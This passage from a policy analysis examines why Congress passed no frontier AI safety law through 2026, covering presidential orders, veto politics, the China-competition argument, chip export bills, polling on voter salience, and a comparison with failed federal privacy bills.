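| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | Agencies had to challenge state laws and restrict some funding | Revocation by any president |
| Legislative framework | March 2026 | Nothing | Congress could ignore it |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Agencies had to design a voluntary review process | Revocation by any president |
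| Letter to Anthropic | June 2026 | Anthropic needed a license to give foreign nationals access | A court could overturn it; Commerce lifted it after 18 days |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No legal duty; companies promised controls and audits | A company could stop complying |

Biden's reporting rule and the letter to Anthropic were the only executive actions that put legal duties on a frontier developer. Neither was still in force by July 2026, so executive action had left developers with voluntary commitments and the possibility that they would receive another such letter.

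### Vetoes and party loyalty

Trump does not appear to have publicly threatened to veto any of the frontier safety bills. He had little need to, because the White House usually issues a formal veto threat when a bill is close to a floor vote, and none of these bills came close to one.

The possibility of a veto could still have discouraged sponsors. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), Charles Cameron argues that much of the veto's effect comes before it is used, because legislators change or drop bills they expect a president to reject. Trump had given sponsors reason to expect him to resist a bill by ruling out mandatory licensing in June and calling the danger a hoax in September. Republicans had also recently seen how hard it was to override him. In January 2026 the House failed to override his veto of a Colorado water project, with a 248 to 177 vote that fell well short of two-thirds, even though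 both chambers had passed the bill without opposition.

A veto threat doesn't always stop a bill. In his first term, Trump vetoed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021, partly because it didn't repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him. In November 2025, he dropped his opposition to the Epstein Files Transparency Act shortly before the House passed it 427 to 1, and he then signed it. These cases suggest that a frontier safety measure could have become law over his objections if it had been part of a defense bill or had enough public support.

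The evidence that Republicans took their position from Trump is mixed. Mike Johnson said the day after the "hoax" posts that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, but he had made similar comments the day before the posts. John Thune, Josh Hawley and Thom Tillis did not adopt Trump's position, but they had already taken positions on AI, and a presidential statement probably matters more to members who haven't. A strict bill would have needed many of its Republican votes from senators who had said little about frontier models.

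### Why Congress could defy a president and still not pass a law

The presidents' preferences can't explain the whole period. Biden stayed in office for almost 15 months after signing his order, and he would probably have signed a bill that made some of it permanent, but Congress didn't send him one. Some of the earlier obstacles were still there in 2025 and 2026, so Trump's opposition can't be the only reason Congress passed nothing in those years.

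Republicans were also willing to defy the Trump administration on AI. The administration favored a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Trump's personal endorsement wasn't enough to get preemption into the defense bill that December. Republican senators could therefore, in principle, have supported safety duties that he disliked.

But blocking a measure the president supports is easier than passing a law he opposes. Four Republican senators were enough to remove the moratorium, whereas overriding a veto of a safety bill would have taken 20, along with about 75 Republicans in the House. Blocking preemption also left existing law in place, so Trump had nothing to veto. The moratorium vote shows that his party didn't always follow him on AI, but it is weak evidence that Congress could have enacted a safety law without his consent.

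The bill would have needed 20 Republican senators only to override a veto, and it isn't certain that Trump would have vetoed it. His administration had drafted an order that reportedly included mandatory testing, and according to the accord he signed in September, it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." He might have signed a modest bill requiring the same audits, but Congress never sent him one, so nobody knows how much he would have accepted.

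## The argument from competition with China

Lawmakers who oppose binding rules for frontier developers often say the rules would help China. A sponsor can answer an objection to preemption or penalties by rewriting a clause, but this argument applies to any duty that takes American companies time or money.

### The case against unilateral rules

On this view, a safety law that binds only American developers would do more harm than good. It would slow them down, because audits take up engineers' time and a government review can hold up a release. The country with the best AI will gain military and economic power, and Americans would be safer with an American lead and some accidents than with a Chinese lead. The law would also do little about Chinese models, so the same dangers would still arrive, but later and from a rival.

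In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued to a House committee that Congress's light-touch policies of the 1990s helped American technology firms become global leaders and put the country on "stronger geopolitical footing."

A duty makes the country safer if it prevents more harm than it adds by raising the chance that China takes the lead. Opponents of duties think a Chinese lead would be so bad that even a small increase in the chance of one outweighs the harm a duty prevents.

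But *p* depends on how long a duty delays developers, which varies greatly among the frontier bills. Getting a license could take months, whereas the FRONTIER Act's incident reports would hardly delay a model. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. Even the act's 45-day provisional suspension would use up a little under a fifth of that lead, and it would apply only to one company in an emergency.

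In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri attacks the argument's assumptions. He notes that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety for such a temporary lead. A narrow lead can also support the opposite conclusion, because even a short delay could erase it.

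Abiri's account of Chinese policy complicates the claim that American rules would be unilateral. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require security assessments and algorithm filings, and make companies uphold "core socialist values." Chinese developers therefore already face binding rules, though these largely concern political content. The government had dropped a plan for blanket licensing, partly to help its companies compete.

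### How members used the argument

Ted Cruz warned about "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia at a Senate hearing in 2016, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). He made the argument six years before ChatGPT, so he didn't invent it to stop the frontier bills.

In June 2023, Chuck Schumer used the rivalry with China as a reason to legislate. He said at the launch of his framework for AI policy that innovation must be "our north star," but warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and "set the rules of the game." The Washington Times (2023) reported that he had started work on a second China competition bill the month before.

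In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that rivaled those of OpenAI and Google at a fraction of the cost. The Independent reported that the release raised concerns that China was catching up despite American limits on chip sales. The first bills introduced in response targeted Chinese technology. Within days Josh Hawley proposed cutting most AI ties with China, and Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, soon proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices.

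When Cruz announced a May 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race," he argued instead that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Sam Altman, who had proposed licensing two years earlier, testified that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." Maria Cantwell, a supporter of stricter rules, agreed that "we want to win against China."

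Mike Johnson made this argument on 15 September 2026, during the public alarm over AI safety. According to Roll Call, he said "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because "we will lose our edge to China." This was a fair objection to the superintelligence ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced that month, which included a pause, but a poor one to the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act or S. 2938, because none of them would halt AI development in general.

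### How often members mention China

Researchers have found that China is a common theme in congressional talk about AI, but they haven't measured what share of members raise it. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), by the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, comes closest. The group used an AI model to sort the topics in testimony from 28 hearings in 2023 and found that Republicans were "far more likely" than Democrats to cite China and competitiveness, but its announcement gave no percentages.

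Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the transcripts of six hearings that Richard Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach identified "AI nationalism," the belief that American companies' AI serves the country's values and interests, as one of three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried at one hearing that China wanted AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values. Leach chose representative passages and didn't count how often each idea came up.

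*I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* (NOTUS, 2026) sorted 256 members by their attitude to AI, using a method it described as "inherently subjective." Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans seemed generally positive, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats seemed generally critical. Republicans repeatedly raised the need to keep pace with China, and some Democrats shared the concern.

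### Persuasion or justification

Even a precise count of how often members cited China would not show whether the argument influenced anyone. Fear of China may have led members to oppose duties they would otherwise have supported, or members who already disliked regulation may have cited China because it was a respectable reason to give. None of the frontier bills got a floor vote, so the argument can't have changed any floor votes on them, but it could have affected who sponsored or scheduled the bills.

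Because DeepSeek's release surprised most of Washington, researchers could use it to test whether the China argument persuades members of Congress. They could compare what the same members said about testing and licensing before and after the release. If the argument persuades people, some members who had supported such requirements should have become less supportive. Researchers could also brief randomly chosen congressional offices on Chinese progress in AI and see whether those offices became less likely than others to cosponsor safety bills.

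Members' objections to particular duties would also help show whether competition with China was their main concern. A member who mainly fears delay should object much more to licensing than to requirements to report incidents or protect against theft. A member who considers a Chinese lead the worst outcome should also want strict limits on chip exports, unless they have a strategic reason to allow sales.

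The evidence so far mostly suggests that members use competition with China to justify positions they hold for other reasons. Roll Call found members citing the AI race to support coal power, faster permits and environmental waivers for mineral refineries. In October 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, cited competition with China while arguing for a federal privacy law, according to The Washington Times. Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute, a group that helps opposing sides draft legislation, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used the narrative "to unlock" other policies. If members can cite China in support of almost any policy, doing so is weak evidence of why they support it.

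DeepSeek's release didn't deter Hawley and Blumenthal from seeking binding rules, since they proposed mandatory testing eight months later. When the Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, most Republicans stayed quiet, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Their silence is hard to reconcile with an overriding fear of a Chinese lead, but some may have accepted the theory that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, and others may not have wanted to oppose Trump.

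Still, the argument may have influenced undecided members. C4ISRNET reported that Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, wondered at a hearing whether American restraints would let China "get very far ahead of us." His remark is better evidence that the argument persuaded members than Cruz's certainty is, because Democrats are less inclined than Republicans to oppose regulation.

Biden's advisers seem to have meant what they said about China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios's account of private conversations with them, in which keeping China from winning came up repeatedly. Yet Biden also ordered developers to report their test results, so someone can sincerely fear China without opposing every duty on developers.

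### The TikTok law

Rivalry with China also led Congress to pass restrictions, including one that ByteDance, TikTok's rich Chinese parent company, fought hard. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. Supporters feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or manipulate what they saw.

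Members introduced a bill to make ByteDance sell TikTok on 5 March 2024. Two days later TikTok urged its users to call Congress, and they flooded House offices with calls. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and the House passed it 352 to 65 on 13 March. Leaders then revised the bill to give ByteDance more time to sell and added it to a foreign aid package. The House passed the part containing it 360 to 58, and the Senate passed the whole package 79 to 18. Biden signed it on 24 April, 50 days after the bill was introduced.

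Congress passed the bill to ban TikTok unless it was sold, even though its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had spent about $8.7 million on federal lobbying in 2023, more than 20 times as much as OpenAI. TikTok also had about 170 million American users, and Trump, then a candidate, opposed the bill.

Passing the law did not guarantee that the government would enforce it. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and ByteDance did not hand control of the American business to a joint venture until a year after the ruling.

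### Chips and the defense bill

Congress had more trouble restricting exports by an American company. The GAIN AI Act, from the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included the act in its version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill. Nvidia then led a lobbying effort, supported by the White House, to remove it, and the final text left it out, according to Eastland. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had called the act "detrimental" to the country.

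Three other bills came closer to passing in 2026. The table shows whom each would regulate.

| Bill | Who would have to comply | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Companies exporting advanced AI chips | Exported chips need location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sellers of advanced chips and of remote access to them | Bars sales of the best chips to China and gives Congress more control over export licenses |
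| MATCH Act | Makers of chip-making equipment, including foreign ones | Seeks allies' agreement to limit sales to China, then extends American controls abroad |

Eastland describes the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban as lasting at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. Lawmakers were circulating revised versions of the bill in November, which may account for the difference.

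Opponents of the chip bills also appealed to competition with China. Huang argued that shutting Nvidia out would give Huawei, its Chinese rival, a protected home market. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, makes a similar argument from the history of satellite export controls. He had voted in 1998 to control satellite exports as strictly as missile exports, and he wrote that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He added that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Those figures are consistent with his argument, but Huawei's sales might have grown without the controls because demand for AI chips was rising.

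*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) supports part of each side's case. It concludes that the controls made AI development in China more costly and uncertain, but that Chinese developers adapted with more efficient models and software.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by mid-July senators were already moving to put all three bills into the fiscal 2027 defense bill. A scandal then gave the bills momentum. In late October, the *New York Times* reported that US officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer based in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair but said he had never believed she was a spy, and Beijing called the allegations unfounded.

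Party leaders soon supported new limits. The Business Times reported that John Thune called them highly probable and that Johnson saw a growing consensus for them. Democrats were about to take over Congress, which gave Republicans another reason to settle the terms while they still controlled the drafting.

The White House was less hostile than it had been in 2025. It added provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act that covered Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). But it hadn't endorsed any of the three bills by mid-November. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, doubted that Trump would veto a defense bill that included them, because he wanted the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein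 in chip sales* (2026).

As of 4 December, congressional negotiators had approved all three bills for inclusion in the final defense text, but neither chamber had voted on it. If the text passes as expected, Congress will have imposed binding AI-related duties on Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, but no safety duties on frontier developers.

The China argument helps explain this. Chip controls are meant to slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones, so they reduce *p* in the inequality above. The GAIN AI Act, which Microsoft publicly supported, might even have sped up American developers by giving them first claim on scarce chips. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said computing power that China bought for civilian use would also serve its military (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). On that reasoning, the danger depends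 on who has the chips, so Congress needn't inspect how an American company trains or tests a model.

Trump also presented the energy permitting law he signed on 3 December as a way to compete with China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The law speeds up construction but also requires new data centers to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or generate their own. Members of both parties accepted a new duty on the AI industry when the same law helped the industry build faster.

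### Could safety rules help the United States compete?

Some supporters of safety duties accept that the United States should stay ahead of China and argue that rules would help. Their best example is security, because a rival that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told the House China committee in April 2026 that China was running an illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities.

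Such a theft would harm the country as well as the company, but the country's lost advantage wouldn't appear in the company's accounts. The company may therefore spend too little on security unless a law requires more. This argument should persuade people who fear a Chinese lead, because a security rule could make that lead less likely. But protecting weights wouldn't stop a Chinese company from training its own model on an American model's answers, and the argument doesn't justify audits for unrelated risks.

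The argument from public trust has less evidence behind it. At a House Science hearing in June 2023, one speaker said that embedding American values in AI was "central to our economic competitiveness and national security," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Distrust can slow the industry. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers in November 2026, Crowell & Moring note. But many people oppose data centers because of electricity prices, which auditing frontier models wouldn't lower.

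A different reply is that leading China isn't enough. If developers can't control a superintelligent system, Americans won't be much safer just because an American company built it. Beall (2025), of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told the House China committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial dominance and one "against time and our own creation." MeriTalk reported that at the same hearing Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that China was trying to dominate artificial general intelligence and announced an AGI Safety Act.

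Beall's reply is persuasive to anyone who takes loss of control seriously, but Trump and Johnson publicly dismissed that danger. The security argument had a better chance with Republicans because it depended only on the belief that China steals technology, which most of them already held. It could have supported a narrow law on protecting model weights, which would have qualified as a frontier AI safety law. It was much less useful to sponsors who wanted independent audits or the power to suspend a model.

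## How much voters cared

Large majorities of Americans told pollsters from 2023 onward that they wanted AI safety rules, yet most members of Congress could ignore the subject without losing votes. The difference between support (which side of an issue voters favor) and salience (how much the issue affects their choice of candidate) helps explain why.

Suppose a district has 300,000 voters, and 80 percent of them want the government to test frontier models while the rest oppose it. If one in 200 supporters would change their vote over the issue, a member who opposes testing loses 1,200 votes. If one in 20 opponents would do the same, a member who backs testing loses 3,000. On gun control, for example, polls in early 2013 found that about 90 percent of Americans favored background checks on all gun buyers, but that April a bill to expand the checks got only 54 votes in the Senate, six short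 of the 60 it needed.

Inaction carries some political risk even when few voters care about an issue. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that members of Congress also worry about opinions voters might form later, for instance after a disaster. But voters can punish a member only if they can trace the harm to something the member did, and a recorded vote makes that much easier. No frontier safety bill reached a floor vote, so no member had a vote against one to defend.

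### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why companies may prefer an inattentive public. He studied fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted when few people were paying attention. Politicians had no electoral reason to master a technical subject, so they deferred to the managers' expertise. Managers lost much of this advantage once the subject became prominent and politicians had to think about voters.

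Frontier AI seemed to fit the conditions for quiet politics in 2023 and 2024. The subject was technical, a few companies had most of the expertise, and Chuck Schumer held his forums behind closed doors. The theory of quiet politics predicts that business will get what it wants in these conditions, but business often didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, failed to get the AI Safety Institute authorized. The theory is therefore better at explaining why nobody forced Congress to act than at explaining who got what they wanted.

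Some political scientists doubt that public attention hurts companies so much. Eileen Keller argued in *Noisy Business Politics* (2018) that companies can also win when the public is paying attention if they tie their interests to something popular, as AI companies do when they warn about losing to China. Culpepper himself argued with Kathleen Thelen in 2020 that people who rely on a technology company's services can become its allies against regulators. AI users have shown little sign of this so far. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 53 percent of American voters use an AI tool at least weekly but that voters still want guardrails.

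### Polls on support and polls on priority

Support was high from the start. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a group that wants stricter AI rules, had YouGov ask people whether they would rather slow down or speed up AI development. In August 2024 Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy, asked whether people worried more that the government would regulate AI too much or too little. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition from China, asked people to choose between safety rules and speed.

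Pollsters measured voters' priorities in several ways. Each month Gallup (2026) asks adults by telephone to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked people which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about. For *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), Pew Research Center asked voters to rate 16 issues one by one. An AP-NORC poll asked what the next Congress should treat as a high priority, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

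| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 1,001 people | Slow down or speed up AI development? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| August 2024 | Pew, 5,410 adults | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| April–May 2025 | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 3,128 adults | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly |
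| January–July 2026 | Gallup, 1,200 adults in July | Most important problem (open answer) | Computers and technology at 1% in April, less in every other month |
| July 2026 | Daniller and colleagues, 2,779 registered voters | One issue candidates should talk about (open answer) | Economic issues 29%; AI not among the answers that reached 4% |
| October 2026 | Pew Research Center, registered voters | How important is each of 16 issues to your vote? | 44% call AI very important, in 11th place; economy 84% |
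| Before the November 2026 election | AP-NORC, registered voters, in Boston 25 News | Should this be a high priority for the next Congress? | New AI laws about 40%; lowering the cost of living about 80% |

The poll questions differ too much to show a trend in support, and there is little evidence from before 2026 of how much priority voters gave AI. Pew asked voters about ten election issues in September 2024, and AI wasn't one of them. That suggests the pollsters didn't consider AI a campaign issue, but it doesn't show how voters would have ranked it. In December 2025 an AP-NORC poll let people name up to five things they wanted the government to work on. About 40 percent named healthcare and about a third named the cost of living, according to AP's *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025).

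AI looks much more important in Pew's October results than in Gallup's, and most of that gap is probably due to how the two polls asked. Gallup asked an open question, so people named what was already on their minds. Pew gave voters a list of 16 issues, which reminded them of AI and let them rate as many issues very important as they liked. Pew's percentages add up to 823, so the average voter rated about eight of the 16 very important.

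Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) used a stricter test by making voters choose one issue from 16. The cost of living came first with 29 percent. AI was not in the top seven, which ended with national security at 4 percent.

Members of Congress act on what they believe voters care about, and few senior staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Six percent chose AI or data centers, with almost no difference between the parties, while 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living.

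### How wording changes the answer

Polls on a California bill, SB 1047, are the clearest example of how a poll sponsor's wording can affect the results. The bill would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The AI Policy Institute polled Californians three times that summer and found between 59 and 70 percent in favor. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, used a description that stressed state bureaucrats and heavy fines on startups, and found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. Most people had probably never heard of the bill, so they were mainly reacting to the descriptions.

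Some poll questions are very easy to agree with. Harbath's survey for the Rainey Center found that 81 percent of voters considered it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters would probably want candidates to have a plan on almost any subject, and this question also combines regulation with jobs. Similarly, TokenFeed's *AI is eating jobs voters have other things on their mind* reports an Ipsos poll in which more than 60 percent of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI for "economic stability and public safety," a goal that someone worried only about layoffs could easily support.

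Survey results also depend on the choice of questions. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found bipartisan agreement on most policies in all 14 of its topics, including AI, but the researchers had chosen questions about policies that had won support from both parties in earlier surveys. This is a reasonable way to look for common ground, but it doesn't show how much of it exists.

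Gallup's 2025 question is better than most because it mentions a drawback of rules, slower development. But 80 percent support for rules in general doesn't mean 80 percent support for the FRONTIER Act's audits or for a federal power to shut models down, and it doesn't show whether people think a federal law should override state laws.

### What changed in 2026

Data centers became a campaign issue before frontier safety did, mostly because of electricity bills. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reported that Georgia Democrats ousted two Republicans from the state's utility commission in November 2025, after one of the winners accused the commission of rubber-stamping rate increases. Feiner's *Public Concern About AI Regulation Outpaces Campaign Focus in US Elections* found that AI regulation, by contrast, was largely absent from campaign platforms despite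 broad support for it.

The Hugging Face breach in July and the September warnings from AI companies' employees then put model safety on front pages in the months before the election. But pollsters hadn't asked the same question about AI as a voting issue just before and just after these events, so it is hard to say how many votes the events influenced.

Many candidates kept talking about data centers. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) describes how Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio over tax breaks for data center developers. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned that the issue was an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck." Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had earlier promised to make his state the center of AI development, said it would stop issuing data center permits. Husted and Abbott both lost their elections.

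The advocacy outlet More Perfect Union counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had called for a federal moratorium on data centers, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. Seventeen of them took seats from Republicans. But they did not necessarily win because of that position, and 2026 was a good year for Democrats generally.

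A few of the winners did have plans for frontier models. Crowell & Moring mention William Lawrence, a new House member from Michigan who campaigned mainly on data centers but also called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, wants to ban superintelligence, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat in California. But Alex Bores, who wrote New York's safety law, lost his primary in June.

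On 3 November, voters in 10 states also decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts are higher, partly because they cover more of the year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia tally of at least 50 measures in 2026.

The measures dealt with power demand, building size, farmland and residents' say over projects. The most common type capped a facility's electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts. Towns have no power to make a company like OpenAI test its models, though they can refuse building permits. Restrictions won 77 percent of the votes cast, but Slade and colleagues put the total at only 265,967 votes. More than half of the measures were in Ohio.

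### The 56 percent

The most quoted evidence that voters cared about AI is an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" one. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute said the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

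The figure can't support that much because the question joins two subjects. A retiree angry about her power bill and an engineer afraid of losing control of superintelligence would give the same answer. News organizations also described the question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin apply the 23 and 33 percent to data centers alone, while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters.

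The main networks, AP and Fox News all used the same SSRS survey in 2026, according to *2026 United States elections*, so CBS's result doesn't independently confirm NBC's. Edwards-Levy (2025) explains in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* that the survey combines interviews at polling places with thousands conducted before the election.

Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked. Roughly nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When some 80,000 voters had to choose a single top issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, and together they accounted for most of the answers, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Calling an issue a major factor also doesn't show which side a voter took, since some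 people presumably voted for candidates who welcomed data centers.

The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August poll of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centers in their community. When asked to explain their views in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Another 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale.

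Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, heard similar complaints while canvassing. He told Capital B that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026).

Still, opposition to data centers is partly related to views of AI. CBS found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data center nearby. Voters who thought AI would help society were more open to one. For some people, a data center may be the only part of the AI industry they can vote against. But even Brendan Steinhauser, whose group campaigns for AI safety, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represented fears about lost jobs and rising energy prices, and didn't mention catastrophic risk.

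### Did low salience stop the safety bills?

Low salience fits the record from 2023 to 2025 reasonably well. Most people wanted rules, but few seem to have based their votes on the issue, and members who let the bills die in December 2024 heard little about it from voters. Low salience can't be the whole explanation, though, because Congress passes many laws that most voters never notice. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Trump administration later used against Anthropic, became law as part of a defense bill with little public attention. The other obstacles to a law had separate causes, though more pressure from voters might have overcome them.

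Autumn 2026 should be a better test of whether public attention mattered, because attention rose and Congress still passed no safety law. Low attention may never have been the main problem. In September the alarm was strong enough to keep John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiating, but they couldn't agree on a text. Greater public concern wouldn't have settled what "reasonable" care meant or which state laws to override, and Trump was calling the danger a hoax.

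Public attention may instead have come too late. The House left for its recess within days of the September warnings, and the members elected in November don't take office until January. The FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, when Jay Obernolte introduced it and 11 by mid-November, which suggests a delayed effect. But the calendar doesn't explain well why Congress failed to act on AI safety in the weeks after the election, when it finished an energy permitting law.

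That law complicates both readings, because its electricity rules for new data centers are close to what angry voters wanted. Before the election, the House had also voted almost unanimously for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which covers the same subject. Public anger was only one reason these bills advanced, but they suggest that Congress can respond quickly to an AI issue when voters clearly care about it, and that in 2026 voters' clear concern was mostly data centers.

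If so, Congress hasn't yet faced strong public pressure for model safety. AP-NORC's question about new AI laws comes closest to measuring that pressure, because it didn't mention data centers. About 40 percent of voters wanted such laws to be a high priority, roughly the same share as wanted Congress to prioritize investigating the Trump administration. That is a large share, but some of those voters may have been thinking about jobs, deepfakes or children rather than model safety. A pollster could learn more by asking half of a sample how much dangerous AI models mattered to their vote and the other half how much data centers did.

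Voters who cared about safety also had trouble telling which party to reward. Daniller and colleagues found in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 23 percent sided with the Republicans and 22 percent with the Democrats. No more than a third chose neither party on any of the other eleven subjects. By October, 54 percent of voters backing Democratic candidates told Pew that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34 percent of those backing Republicans. The Republicans who controlled the floor in 2026 therefore had less reason to fear their own voters over AI than the Democrats who will replace them.

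## Privacy and children's online safety bills compared

Congress has spent longer trying to regulate data privacy and children's online safety than frontier AI, but it hasn't enacted the main bills on either. Many of the same companies, committees and party leaders were involved in all three. An explanation for the failure of the AI bills is more convincing if it also fits these older cases, or if there is a clear reason why it shouldn't.

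### Two bipartisan privacy bills

Federal law protects certain kinds of personal data, such as medical records held by doctors and insurers, but no general law limits what companies can do with data about their customers. Congress came closest to passing one in 2022, with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican, wrote the bill with Roger Wicker, a Republican senator from Mississippi. It would have let companies collect only the data they needed for a permitted purpose, such as delivering a product, and required the largest companies to assess whether their algorithms might cause harm.

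Two disputes had stopped earlier bills. Republicans and most companies wanted one national law to replace state laws, while Democrats wanted a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies that broke the rules. As a compromise, the bill would have overridden most state privacy laws and allowed some lawsuits starting two years after it took effect. The committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, but it never reached the House floor, according to Legis1, which tracks legislation in Congress.

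Both votes against the bill came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. California had one of the country's strictest privacy laws, which voters had strengthened in 2020, and a new agency to enforce it. Eshoo proposed an amendment to let states set stricter rules than the federal law, but the committee voted it down. In September House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, said the bill didn't guarantee the same essential protections as California's laws, and she never scheduled a House vote. Californians made up 42 of about 220 House Democrats, so a vote could have split her party.

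Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposed the bill. She considered its enforcement too weak, partly because the bill would have delayed lawsuits and let companies send many disputes to private arbitration. Even if the House had passed the bill, she could have stopped it by not holding a markup.

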